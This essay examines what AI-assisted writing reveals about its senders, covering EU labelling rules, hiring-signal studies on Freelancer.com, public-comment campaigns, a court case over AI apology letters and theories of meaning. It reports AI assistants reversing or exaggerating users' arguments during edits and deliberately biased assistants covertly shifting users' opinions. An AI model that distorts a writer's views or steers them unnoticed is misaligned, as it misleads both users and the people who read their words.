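Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act contains the main European duties to disclose AI-made text. They began to apply on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026). Providers, who develop AI systems, must make sure that people know when they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious, and must mark generated output so that software can detect it. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to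 inform the public on matters of public interest.

The marking duty also has a later date, 2 December 2026, according to BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*. This date apparently applies to systems that were already on the market in August, under a revision of the Act called the Digital Omnibus. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes the revision as delaying some requirements.

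The exemptions from the EU AI Act's labelling rules cover much everyday writing. Montti (2026), in *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*, lists four ways a publisher may avoid the label. Under the Act, a deployer need not disclose AI text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Providers need not mark the output of tools that only help with standard editing. Capital's *Firmele nu trebuie să eticheteze automat textele realizate cu AI* reports the European Commission's explanation that companies don't have to label everything they draft with AI.

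These rules would have done little in the cases above. An editor who knew that a model had polished a column by Hoskins would not have had to label it after reviewing it and taking responsibility for it. A message to one victim isn't published text, and a swindler who uses a chatbot is unlikely to disclose that. A label also tells readers how a text was made, but the main lie in these cases was about who had sent it. A label would not necessarily make the argument less persuasive, either.

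### What developers prohibit

OpenAI bans covert influence operations, which it defines in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. The rule concerns concealment, so an angry or moving style isn't itself a violation. ChatGPT sometimes refuses such work, as when it refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But related efforts continued with other tools, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*.

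Developers also publish safety frameworks that name the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had opposite policies on manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities tracked in its Preparedness Framework, choosing to handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

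A threshold of this kind could flag a model that persuades far better than people do. It would probably not have stopped the false journalists, who needed only competent prose and a plausible name. Investigating accounts suits that problem better, but a company can investigate and close only accounts on its own service, which leaves out anyone running a downloaded model.

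## What a written application shows about effort and ability

The false journalists used a model to hide who they were. Most job applicants give their real names, but they also have a reason to let a model write for them, because they want to seem keen and capable and an employer can't fully check either before hiring. Economists have a standard explanation for why an application letter can be informative in this situation, and they have used a large online job market to study what happened when tailored letters became easy to write.

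### Spence's costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because an employer often learns how productive a worker is only afterwards. Until then, the employer has to judge applicants by what they show. Spence used "signal" for things applicants can change at some cost, such as their education, and he counted time and trouble as costs along with money. A signal can separate able applicants from the rest only if it costs the able ones less. Otherwise both groups would make the same choice and the employer couldn't tell them apart.

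Suppose half the applicants for a job are able and half are less able. Tailoring a letter to the job takes an able applicant 10 units of effort. It takes a less able one 40, because that person must first work out what the job involves. Both value being thought able at 25 units. If the employer assumes that anyone who tailors a letter is able, an able applicant gains 15 by tailoring (25 − 10), and a less able one would lose 15 (25 − 40). Only able applicants therefore tailor their letters, so the employer's assumption is correct. The same result holds whenever the value of being thought able is between the two amounts of effort.

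Then a language model cuts both costs to 1. Everyone tailors, the employer finds that half of the people with tailored letters are less able, and a tailored letter now brings only the average benefit, 12.5. Applicants still can't safely stop tailoring, because the employer may assume that anyone with a generic letter is less able. They keep 11.5 (12.5 − 1) if they tailor but might get nothing if they don't. Spence also described this outcome, in which a requirement persists although employers learn nothing from it.

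The able are worse off than before (11.5 instead of 15) and the less able are better off (11.5 instead of 0). Applicants gain overall because they spend less on letters. Spence showed that signalling can even leave everyone worse off. If tailoring had originally cost the able 20, they would have kept only 5, when everyone could have had 12.5 without letters. The loss, once letters are easy to write, is that employers can no longer match people to the right jobs.

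However, a language model may not reduce the effort of applying to the same level for everyone. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that when imitation gets easier, able applicants may have to produce more to stand out. Suppose a tailored document now takes an able applicant 4 units of effort and a less able one 5, because the less able one has more to correct. One document no longer separates them, but the employer could ask for five. Five would take a less able applicant 25 units, which equals the whole benefit, so they would gain nothing by trying. Able applicants would need 20 units to prove their ability, twice as much as before the language model existed. If both groups needed exactly the same effort per document, no number of documents would separate them.

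### Tailored letters on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested the account with data from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs, which drew 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. For most applicants, the website also recorded the time between opening a job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half, so the effort an application could signal was very small.

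A language model measured tailoring by comparing each letter with the job post and giving it 0, 1 or 2 on nine criteria. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal. The other four, such as clear English and relevant experience, were more general and counted half as much. A letter got no credit for tailoring if it was almost identical to another by the same person. Scores ran from 0 to 18.

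| Observed on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Higher chance of a five-star result with one standard deviation more tailoring | About 5 percentage points | None detectable |

The second row shows how much employers were willing to pay for tailoring. The amount fell sharply but not to zero, although the later figure drops to about $11 after adjusting for which applicants used the website's own AI writing tool. The last row covers only people who got the job, and far fewer of them in the later period (1,659 compared with 8,185). It suggests that employers were still paying something for tailoring after it had stopped predicting good work.

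Effort still predicted good work. In both periods, freelancers who took twice as long over an application were about 3 percentage points more likely to finish the job with five stars. But employers can't see how long an application took, and the letter had become a poor indicator of it. Letters from the website's AI tool averaged 11.9 for tailoring, and among those letters, the ones that took longer scored lower.

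### A simulated market without the signal

The records don't show how able each freelancer was, so Galdin and Silbert estimated it. They built a mathematical model of the pre-ChatGPT market, in which able people find it easier to put effort into a letter, and inferred each applicant's probable ability from their price and time. They then simulated the same market with letters that revealed nothing, so employers had to choose by price and by facts such as an applicant's reputation and country.

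In the simulated market, employers hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The visible facts are a poor substitute for letters because they account for only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability. Able freelancers also tend to need higher pay, so they are hired less often when price matters more. Average pay falls by 5%. Employers are no worse off, since they hire less able people but pay them less.

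These changes in who gets hired are simulated, not observed. The simulation assumes that letters have become worthless as a signal and that employers find nothing to replace them, whereas the real employers still gave tailoring some weight. Nobody tested the freelancers, so "ability" here means whatever quality made it easier to write a good letter and was valuable to employers. The 19% and 14% are best read as estimates of how much a complete loss of the signal would matter in this one market.

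### A writing tool for some of the workers

The website launched its AI writing tool in April 2023, but only for people on certain paid plans. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) used this restriction to separate the tool's effect from other changes at the time. They compared how letters changed among people with and without the tool, using jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Their measure of tailoring was simpler than Galdin and Silbert's: it counted the words a letter shared with the job post, giving more weight to rarer words.

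Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, including the many letters written without it. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. The people who had tailored least beforehand gained the most, which would be expected to make tailoring a less informative signal. Vaccari cites a 2026 study by Abbas Nejad and colleagues that also found larger improvements in weaker applicants' cover letters.

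Before the launch, applicants with more tailored letters were more likely to get a callback, meaning the employer started a private chat with them. This link weakened by 52% afterwards, and the link with job offers disappeared. Employers who had recently hired for similar work discounted tailoring more than others. The 52% figure compares the market before and after the launch, so it is weaker evidence about the tool than the comparison between people with and without it. GPT-4 had come out only a month earlier and may have contributed to the change.

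The link with callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the others, some of which may have been written with ChatGPT. Even so, people who still wrote every letter themselves probably got less credit for it, as we would expect from Robbins and Blundell's argument about distrust.

Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled or that freelancers completed. This doesn't contradict the simulation, which predicts a fall of only 1.5% in hiring and a much larger change in which people get the jobs. The results on pay fit the simulation less well. It predicts a 5% fall in the average winning price, but Cui and colleagues saw no fall in the five months after the launch. Over Galdin and Silbert's longer period, the average winning price fell from $113 to $108, but applicants' asking prices also fell in general, and much else about the market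 had changed.

People could edit what the tool wrote, but they sent more than three-quarters of the letters within a minute. When the same person spent about three minutes longer on a letter, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given that only 0.44% of these applications succeeded. People may spend longer on jobs that suit them, so the editing may not have caused the offers. But employers may still notice some kinds of care that a count of matching words does not measure.

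### Judging people whose experience is known

Researchers can avoid having to estimate ability by running an experiment. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), 343 people wrote short pitches for a job or a new business. Each person wrote about one field they had experience in and one they did not, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Evaluators with hiring or investing experience read the pitches, knowing which ones had involved ChatGPT, and estimated the probability that each writer had experience in the field.

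Evaluators rated the ChatGPT pitches slightly higher but didn't think their writers were more experienced. Whether or not the writers used ChatGPT, evaluators put the average chance that a writer was experienced at 45%, when the true figure was 50%. But ChatGPT made it harder for them to tell experienced writers from inexperienced ones. Their errors rose by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure, and they were willing to pay about $2 more for an independent check, such as a background investigation.

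The loss of accuracy was modest, partly because accuracy was already low. Error can be measured as the squared difference between the evaluator's probability that a writer has experience and the truth, which is 1 if the writer has experience and 0 if not. The average error was 0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the evaluators did in either condition. Experienced writers did get higher ratings for their pitches, so the text contained some information about experience, but the evaluators were too confident in their use of it.

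In Cowgill and colleagues' theory, a model can make writing more or less informative, depending on whom it helps most. If it helps beginners more than experts, the two groups' pitches become more alike, as happened on average in the experiment. If it helps experts much more, the gap between the groups widens and evaluators can tell them apart more easily. The experiment took place in 2023, and a beginner may have much less to add to what a current model writes.

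### Privilege and native fluency

Well-written letters may never have been a fair measure of ability, because how hard they are to write also depends on schooling, native language and having a friend who can edit. Suppose an able applicant in the earlier example writes in a second language, so their cost of tailoring a letter is 30. This exceeds the benefit of 25, so they send a generic letter and the employer assumes they lack ability. A language model that cuts everyone's cost to 1 removes this disadvantage and raises the applicant's return from 0 to 11.5, but they still have no way to show that they are better than average. Spence listed signalling costs that differ between social groups as one of the questions his paper left open.

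Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com paid for the five criteria about the particular job, but found no reliable sign that they paid for the four general ones, which included clear English. This suggests that the signal that lost its value there was mostly attention to the job rather than polish. However, the general score combined English with skills and experience, and coding may be unusual. An employer hiring a receptionist or a lawyer might care much more about polish.

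Other evidence supports the objection. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, ChatGPT made evaluators more accurate about writers from countries where English isn't the main language. Among these writers, it helped people with experience more than people without. The researchers suggest that someone who has worked in education knows the field's English terms and can use them to guide ChatGPT, even if their English is otherwise weak. Cui and colleagues also cite a study by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which software that mainly corrected spelling and grammar helped job seekers get hired without making employers less satisfied. If correcting errors had hidden a lack of ability, employers' satisfaction should have fallen.

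However, employers who stop trusting letters may rely on something less fair. Galdin and Silbert estimate that, before ChatGPT, employers would pay about $75 more for a freelancer from continental Europe than for one from South Asia with the same price, reputation and apparent ability. A good letter was one way to overcome that disadvantage. In the simulated market without letters, hiring rates for groups such as these changed much less than hiring rates by ability. The simulation therefore doesn't predict a large increase in this kind of discrimination, though it suggests that individuals from a disfavoured country would have lost a way to stand out.

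### What employers can use instead

After the tool's launch, employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to work histories. Cui and colleagues found that the link between an applicant's reputation score and callbacks grew by 22%, while the link with job offers didn't change significantly. A history of satisfied customers is hard for a model to fake because it takes months of actual work, but newcomers don't have one. In Galdin and Silbert's data, people who had never been hired on the website sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards, so employers were relying more on work histories while a growing share of applications came from people without one.

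A supervised work trial would give newcomers a chance. If an hour's test cost an able applicant 5 and a less able one 30, the benefit of 25 would again lie between the two costs, and only able applicants would take the test. But the average coding job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and an employer can't supervise 63 trials for a job that pays about $100. Employers would need some other way to choose whom to test. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial contracts, which let an employer learn from the work itself.

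More testing might not give employers more information. In Vaccari's model, the company that sells the writing tool responds to how much employers verify. Raising the minimum amount of verification can lead the company to design and price its tool for less able applicants instead of able ones, which makes the written part of the application less informative. This is a theoretical possibility that depends on a single company dominating the market.

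Universities have fewer substitutes for written applications, because school-leavers have no customer reviews. Cui and colleagues warn that the loss of written signals could do more harm in admissions and among people looking for a first job. Isley and colleagues found that AI-written essays carry a penalty in admissions. This gives applicants some reason to write their own essays, but the penalty is imprecise because admissions officers recognise AI writing unreliably. A university could instead ask applicants to write under supervision, which would show what they can do alone in an hour, but not how much effort they would make over a month.

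## What AI-assisted text shows about a person's opinions and feelings

A university can make applicants write under supervision, but nobody supervises people writing apologies or letters to legislators. Most AI-assisted messages like these come from a person who asked for the text and sent it under their own name, so the text is presumably related to what that person thinks. How closely depends on what the model changed and whether the sender noticed.

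### What happens to an argument when a model edits it

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Twenty-eight of those 55 generated little or none of their text with the model, and their essays resembled the unaided ones. The other 27 relied on it heavily, and the share of their essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people who wrote alone. These heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were just as satisfied with them.

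Participants decided how much to use the model, so the model may not have caused the neutrality. Someone with no firm view on money and happiness might be more willing to let the model write the essay, and would have written a neutral one without it.

The second part of the study avoids this problem because the essays already existed. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 86 students had argued for or against self-driving cars, received an expert's feedback and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from improving the whole essay to correcting only its grammar. They compared the essays using embeddings that capture meaning instead of style. The models moved the essays further than the students' revisions had, and all in roughly the same direction, while the students' revisions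 had gone in many different directions.

One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, which was supposed to correct the grammar, changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. It also dropped "perhaps" and kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, which no longer follows. Another student supported self-driving cars but listed several drawbacks, including lost profits in other industries and situations that the technology can't handle. GPT-5 mini kept the student's conclusion but replaced the list with a remark that the technology is "imperfect", so a reader can't tell which objections the student had considered.

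These examples show that such changes happen, but the embeddings can't show how often, because a sentence and its opposite may use nearly the same words. Some of the experts' feedback also concerned claims and evidence, so a model may have changed an argument in response. Feedback doesn't fully explain the changes, though, since those in emotional language were larger without it.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) excludes from its analysis cases where AI reversed the writer's argument, on the grounds that people would be unlikely to share a post that contradicts their views. That is probably right for a short post, but a smaller change, such as the removal of "perhaps", is much easier to overlook.

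### Fewer pronouns and more emotional words

The heavy users' essays had about half as many pronouns as the essays people wrote alone. When the models made general revisions to the students' essays, pronouns fell by 40% to 60%, and even minimal edits removed 31% to 56%. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. These counts include words like "it" and "they", so they don't show how many "I"s were lost. But the heavy users' arguments were also less personal, relying more on statistics and expert opinion, while people who wrote alone drew more on their own experience. Without that experience, it is harder for a reader to tell why the writer holds an opinion, since anybody could quote the same statistics.

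Emotional words became more common in the general revisions. Positive words rose by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%, while the students had changed either kind by less than 5%. Abdulhai and colleagues counted these words with a dictionary that links English words to emotions. Such a count doesn't show whether anyone feels the emotion, because "fatal" counts as negative whether the writer is upset or calmly describing a crash.

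### How the sender comes across

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured what readers infer from AI-assisted text. In the study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political proposals with a rating from 0 to 100, a list of reasons and a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a new paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the original paragraph, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs and their writers without knowing that AI was involved.

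In AI-assisted text, people seemed more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (7.8), more hopeful (9.1) and less angry (3.7) than in their own words. Writers who had sounded unsure changed the most in confidence. Those at the 10th percentile for confidence gained 18.3 points, compared with 2.6 for those at the 90th, which makes it harder for a reader to distinguish a firm opinion from a tentative one. The distortion was smaller, but still present, when the model worked from the person's whole paragraph.

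AI made opinions look stronger here but produced more neutral essays in the American study. This is probably because the British participants always gave the model an opinion, while someone writing about money and happiness could ask for an essay without having an opinion. A model may strengthen an opinion it receives and avoid taking sides when it receives none.

Röttger and colleagues compared how people came across in AI-assisted paragraphs and in their own writing. But people's own writing may not show how they really feel, since a clumsy writer can sound less certain than they are. Participants preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. So some of what the researchers call distortion may represent people's opinions more accurately. This is less plausible when AI makes views seem more extreme, because most participants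 said they would not want that.

They accepted such text anyway, editing only 23% of the AI paragraphs and mostly making minor changes. Warning a new group of writers that AI tends to exaggerate opinions had no reliable effect on how often they edited. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help either. The researchers reduced the exaggeration by 54.6% by having the model write several drafts and choosing the one that a trained program predicted would distort the writer's position least. But writers then preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. They liked text that sounded confident and clear, and the chosen drafts sounded less confident and less clear. A company that wants people to enjoy its writing assistant therefore has little reason to make it more faithful to their opinions.

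Peer reviews for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, give some reason to doubt that people take more care when their reputation is at stake. Reviewers must not generate reviews with AI, and senior colleagues can see their names, but a detector still classified 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues studied about 9,000 papers that each had one human review and one AI review. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones, and focused less on whether a paper was clear and more on whether others could reproduce its results. The AI may not have caused these differences, because reviewers who hand the job to a model may be more lenient anyway.

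### Editing a draft to sound like oneself

Wedding vows call for a personal style in a way that political opinions don't. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to choose kinds of writing in which their own style mattered to them, such as vows or a letter of apology. Participants planned the details of each text. They wrote some texts alone, and for others they edited a draft of about 150 words, which OpenAI's o4-mini had written from their details, to sound like themselves.

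The researchers measured style with embeddings of the kind that authorship software uses. Editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation closer to the person's unaided writing, and made them sound more like that person in particular, not just more human. But the edited texts were still much closer to the model's style than to their editor's. They also resembled other participants' edited texts more than they resembled the same person's unaided writing. Participants nevertheless thought their edited drafts were as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone.

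Part of the measured gap may come from length, because the unaided texts could be as short as 150 characters and style is hard to measure in so few words. Participants also invented the details to protect their privacy, so their apologies weren't for real events. People might edit more when they care about the recipient.

The details still came from the participants. A model has no information about where a couple met unless somebody provides it. So a specific memory in vows is better evidence about the sender than the rhythm of the sentences, although it shows what the sender remembers more clearly than what they feel.

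### Assistants that favour one side

An AI assistant can also change an opinion that its user already had. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by independent judges, and their answers to a survey afterwards.

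*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 2,582 people in two experiments. In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing in schools while an assistant suggested phrases that favoured it. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote without it. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't account for the whole shift.

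About 30% of the participants with the assistant accepted none of its words, but their opinions shifted too. This may be because they still had to think about the suggestions they rejected. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with an opinionated assistant spend less time recalling their own ideas and more time evaluating and developing the ones it offers.

For the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks beforehand. The assistant favoured one side on the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. Most people thought the suggestions were balanced and denied that the assistant had influenced them.

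The researchers measured only short-term effects, with assistants they had biased on purpose. An ordinary assistant may be less consistently biased, and *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier findings as mixed on whether an assistant's bias passes into its users' writing. But where it does, asking senders whether they agree with their own text won't reveal the influence, because they do agree with it, at least for the moment.

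### Letters to politicians and public bodies

A member of parliament's staff try to work out what each constituent who writes to them wants and how much it matters to that person. About half the emails to one British Labour MP's office now involve AI in some way, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026), which cites the *Guardian*. A Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), adds that a union for MPs' staff says the number of cases has at least doubled in some offices.

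Polished letters can make it harder to see what someone wants. Britain's information regulator says, in the same summary, that AI-written requests tend to be long and repetitive and may contain invented facts, so staff struggle to identify what the sender needs. Some letters cite foreign court cases that don't apply in Britain. Staff still have to read them, because the sender may have a genuine grievance.

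Loosemore (2026) argues in *The end to governing in prose* that British public services have quietly treated the effort of writing as a rough sign of sincerity and need. He thinks this was often wrong even before AI. He proposes that the government use what it already knows about people, with their consent, to offer them what they are entitled to and ask them to correct any mistakes. That could work for a benefit that depends on income, but it would not help an MP who wants to know what constituents think of a bill, since no government record contains their opinions. A caseworker can phone some of the constituents who wrote in and ask them, which takes time but shows whether they know and care about what their letters say.

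### Comments on a regulation

In June 2025, the agency that regulates air pollution around Los Angeles considered charging manufacturers fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 comments against the plan, while a typical agenda item gets fewer than half a dozen. The agency's board rejected the plan 7 to 5. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found that the comments had come through CiviClick, a company that sells AI tools for writing custom letters. How the campaign used AI remains unclear.

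The agency's security staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Only five replied. Two confirmed their comments, and three said they knew nothing about the ones sent in their names. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, because people who have never written to an agency may be more likely to ignore its email, or more likely to reply in alarm. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that environmental and health groups have since asked officials to investigate.

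People inside the agency believe the comments almost certainly influenced the vote. The board also had other reasons to hesitate, including opposition from almost 40 local governments and a federal prosecutor's threat of legal action.

An agency can read a comment for its argument or count it as a sign of public opposition. If a comment gives the cost of rewiring an old house for an electric heater, the agency can check the figure, whoever sent it. The count is useful only if the agency knows that real people agreed to send the comments. It could check by contacting a random sample of the supposed senders and continuing to try those who don't answer. A properly conducted opinion poll would measure opposition better, because even 20,000 authentic comments come from people a campaign chose to approach.

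### Survey answers

Polls have a related weakness when people type their answers. Researchers normally infer that a respondent already held the opinion, or at least formed it without help. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* notes that autocomplete already offers to fill in surveys as well as emails. The experiments with biased assistants suggest that an answer written with autocomplete may partly report an opinion the respondent formed while typing.

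Typed answers could also make the public look more divided than it is, if people let a model write them and it strengthens their views as it did in the British study. Researchers can check for this by asking for a rating first and an explanation afterwards, then seeing whether the explanation sounds more extreme than the rating. If a survey repeats its questions, they can also compare answers with those from weeks earlier, which is how the second autocomplete experiment detected a change that its participants denied.

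### Remorse in court

In February 2026, a woman in Christchurch, New Zealand, was due to be sentenced for burning down the house she rented. Her lawyer told the court that she had written letters of apology. Judge Tom Gilbert had asked two AI tools to draft a letter to a judge expressing remorse. He concluded from the results that her letters were AI-generated "with tweaks around the edges", according to ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI to write apology letters*. She admitted that she had used AI to help write them.

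Nobody in court argued that using AI to write apology letters proved the arsonist wasn't sorry. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters*, her lawyer said that some defendants can't find the right words and look for help, and the prosecutor accepted that she might be remorseful. Gilbert said he didn't think badly of her for using AI, but that a computer-generated letter did "not really take me anywhere" in judging whether her remorse was genuine.

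He had a point. Courts can learn less from letters of apology now, just as employers learn less from tailored application letters, because a defendant who isn't sorry can produce a good letter almost as easily as one who is. Letters of apology were never very strong evidence, since a defendant hoping for a shorter sentence has an obvious reason to write one. But a letter in the defendant's own words might at least have shown what she understood about the harm she had caused.

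Gilbert reduced the sentence by 5% for remorse, half of the 10% her lawyer had asked for. From a starting point of 45 months, the difference is a little over two months. He may have doubted her remorse for other reasons as well. She had offered to pay reparations but had saved nothing towards them since pleading guilty almost a year earlier. Her lawyer argued that this didn't show a lack of remorse either. A judge could also ask a defendant what she would say to the family who owned the house. She could prepare an answer, but she would have to respond to follow-up questions herself.

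### The speechwriter defence

People have long sent form letters and printed cards, and they hold a president to a speech that someone else wrote. Choosing a text and signing it commits the sender to what it says. On this view, an AI-assisted letter is good evidence of what its sender thinks, because the sender could have decided not to send it.

The British study gives this defence some support. Participants had already written their own paragraphs when they chose the AI versions, so they weren't simply saving work. They strictly preferred their own paragraph in only 15.7% of cases. For someone who struggles to write, a model's draft may be a more accurate statement of what they think than their own.

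The defence holds when the sender has read the text and the reader needs to know only what the sender stands behind, such as a request, a promise or a position on a bill. It doesn't cover the three Californians who knew nothing of their comments, because they hadn't chosen or signed anything. It applies better to a text's main point than to its details. People who leave most drafts unedited have probably endorsed the side the paragraph takes, but not necessarily how strongly it puts the case.

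AI-assisted text can mislead readers who take it as a sign of something besides agreement, such as effort or strong feeling. Form letters and printed cards rarely mislead anyone this way. An office that receives 500 identical letters can see that each sender did little more than add a name, and everyone knows that the verse in a card came from the shop. CiviClick advertises custom letters as an alternative to repetitive ones, and that variation hides how little each sender may have done. People disagree about AI-assisted wedding vows for a similar reason. Baumler and colleagues cite an online discussion in which some people found them "icky" while others saw no difference from adapting sample vows. The vows bind the couple as promises either way, but they may mislead a partner who takes them as evidence of care and believes the other wrote every word. Telling the partner beforehand would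 prevent that.

The comparison with speechwriters is weakest when the assistant's own leanings affect what it writes. A speechwriter normally learns what one client thinks, and any views the speechwriter adds affect one politician's speeches. A popular assistant helps millions of people, and any leaning it has shifts all their letters in the same direction. Each person may sincerely agree with the letter they sign, but an office that counts the letters will be measuring the assistant's leaning as well as the senders' opinions.

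## What a model's tone shows about the model

A person who signs a letter that a model drafted takes responsibility for its words. When a chatbot deletes the wrong file and writes "I am sorry", no person has signed the message, but a user might still take it as a sign that the chatbot registered the mistake and will be more careful. Philosophers, literary critics and computer scientists disagree about whether the message is an apology at all. Part of their dispute goes back to a puzzle about whether a poem means anything if waves happen to leave it on a beach.

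### A poem left by a wave

In their 1982 essay *Against Theory*, the literary theorists Knapp and Michaels imagined a walker who finds a stanza by Wordsworth in the sand. The walker can read it without wondering who wrote it, but has assumed an author without noticing. Then a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza beneath the first. Now the walker wants an explanation, and Knapp and Michaels argued that there are only two kinds. Either something capable of intentions wrote the lines, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or erosion produced them by accident. If it was an accident, they argued, the marks only look like words.

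Knapp and Michaels thought language without intention was impossible, so for machines, "the only real issue is whether computers are capable of intentions", as *Against Theory, now with bots! On the Persistent Fallacy of Intentionless Speech* quotes them. They held that answering this would take evidence, not a theory of meaning. In their story, a small submarine then surfaces offshore and people in lab coats climb out, cheering that the experiment worked. The walker would change their mind again and accept the marks as a poem.

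On this argument, the chatbot's "I am sorry" is an apology only if the chatbot can intend one. Otherwise it just resembles an apology, as the marks in the sand resemble a poem. Katz takes Knapp and Michaels' more recent position to be that ChatGPT's output isn't really text (*Presence in Language Learning Models*, 2023). The developers who trained the model to apologise are another possible author, like the people in the submarine, but they don't know about this user's file, so they can hardly be sorry that it was deleted.

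The critic Toril Moi objects that anyone who sees the lines on the beach recognises them as words, and can't turn them back into mere marks by a "willed forgetting". The legal scholars Collins and Skover go further, arguing that a message gets its meaning from its recipient, and that American free speech law should therefore protect the output of programs such as Siri. *Against Theory, now with bots!* replies that someone who reads the lines has already treated them as intentional.

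Moi seems right about the words, since a user understands "I am sorry" without first deciding what a chatbot is. But an apology also needs somebody who apologises, and the reader can't supply that. Even a human author's intention can be hard to determine. Katz points out that a student who sounds fascinated by an essay topic may be fascinated, or may have learned that teachers reward fascination. Post-training rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, so an assistant may apologise because apologies earned good ratings.

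The wave's poem has no connection with anything that happened on the beach, but a model writes "I am sorry" far more often after a complaint than after thanks. So even if the apology isn't a message in Grice's sense, it could still be a sign of something, as spots are a sign of measles.

### Form without meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on linguistic form (the words themselves) cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives. A summary of the paper quotes their definition of meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and communicative intent (what a speaker is trying to get across).

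Kottke's *The Octopus Test for Large Language Model AIs* retells a well-known thought experiment in which two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, talk by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually replies in place of one of them. Even if it had never seen a leg, it could answer news of a broken one with "I'm so sorry" at the right moment.

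Bender and Koller also connect meaning with intent, but differently from Knapp and Michaels. *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* draws the contrast using *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a later paper that Bender co-wrote. In that paper, meaning and intent are separate things and words need intent to ground them, while Knapp and Michaels deny that the two can be separated. For Bender and Koller, then, "I am sorry" can be a good English sentence whose meaning the model never learned, but Knapp and Michaels would say there was no meaning to learn if nobody intended the sentence.

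The argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Developers now also train assistants on people's ratings and on whether the assistants' programs work. A model that has learned from thousands of failed programs has received feedback from something other than human writing, although that feedback may not give it any grasp of regret.

### The speaker inside the prediction

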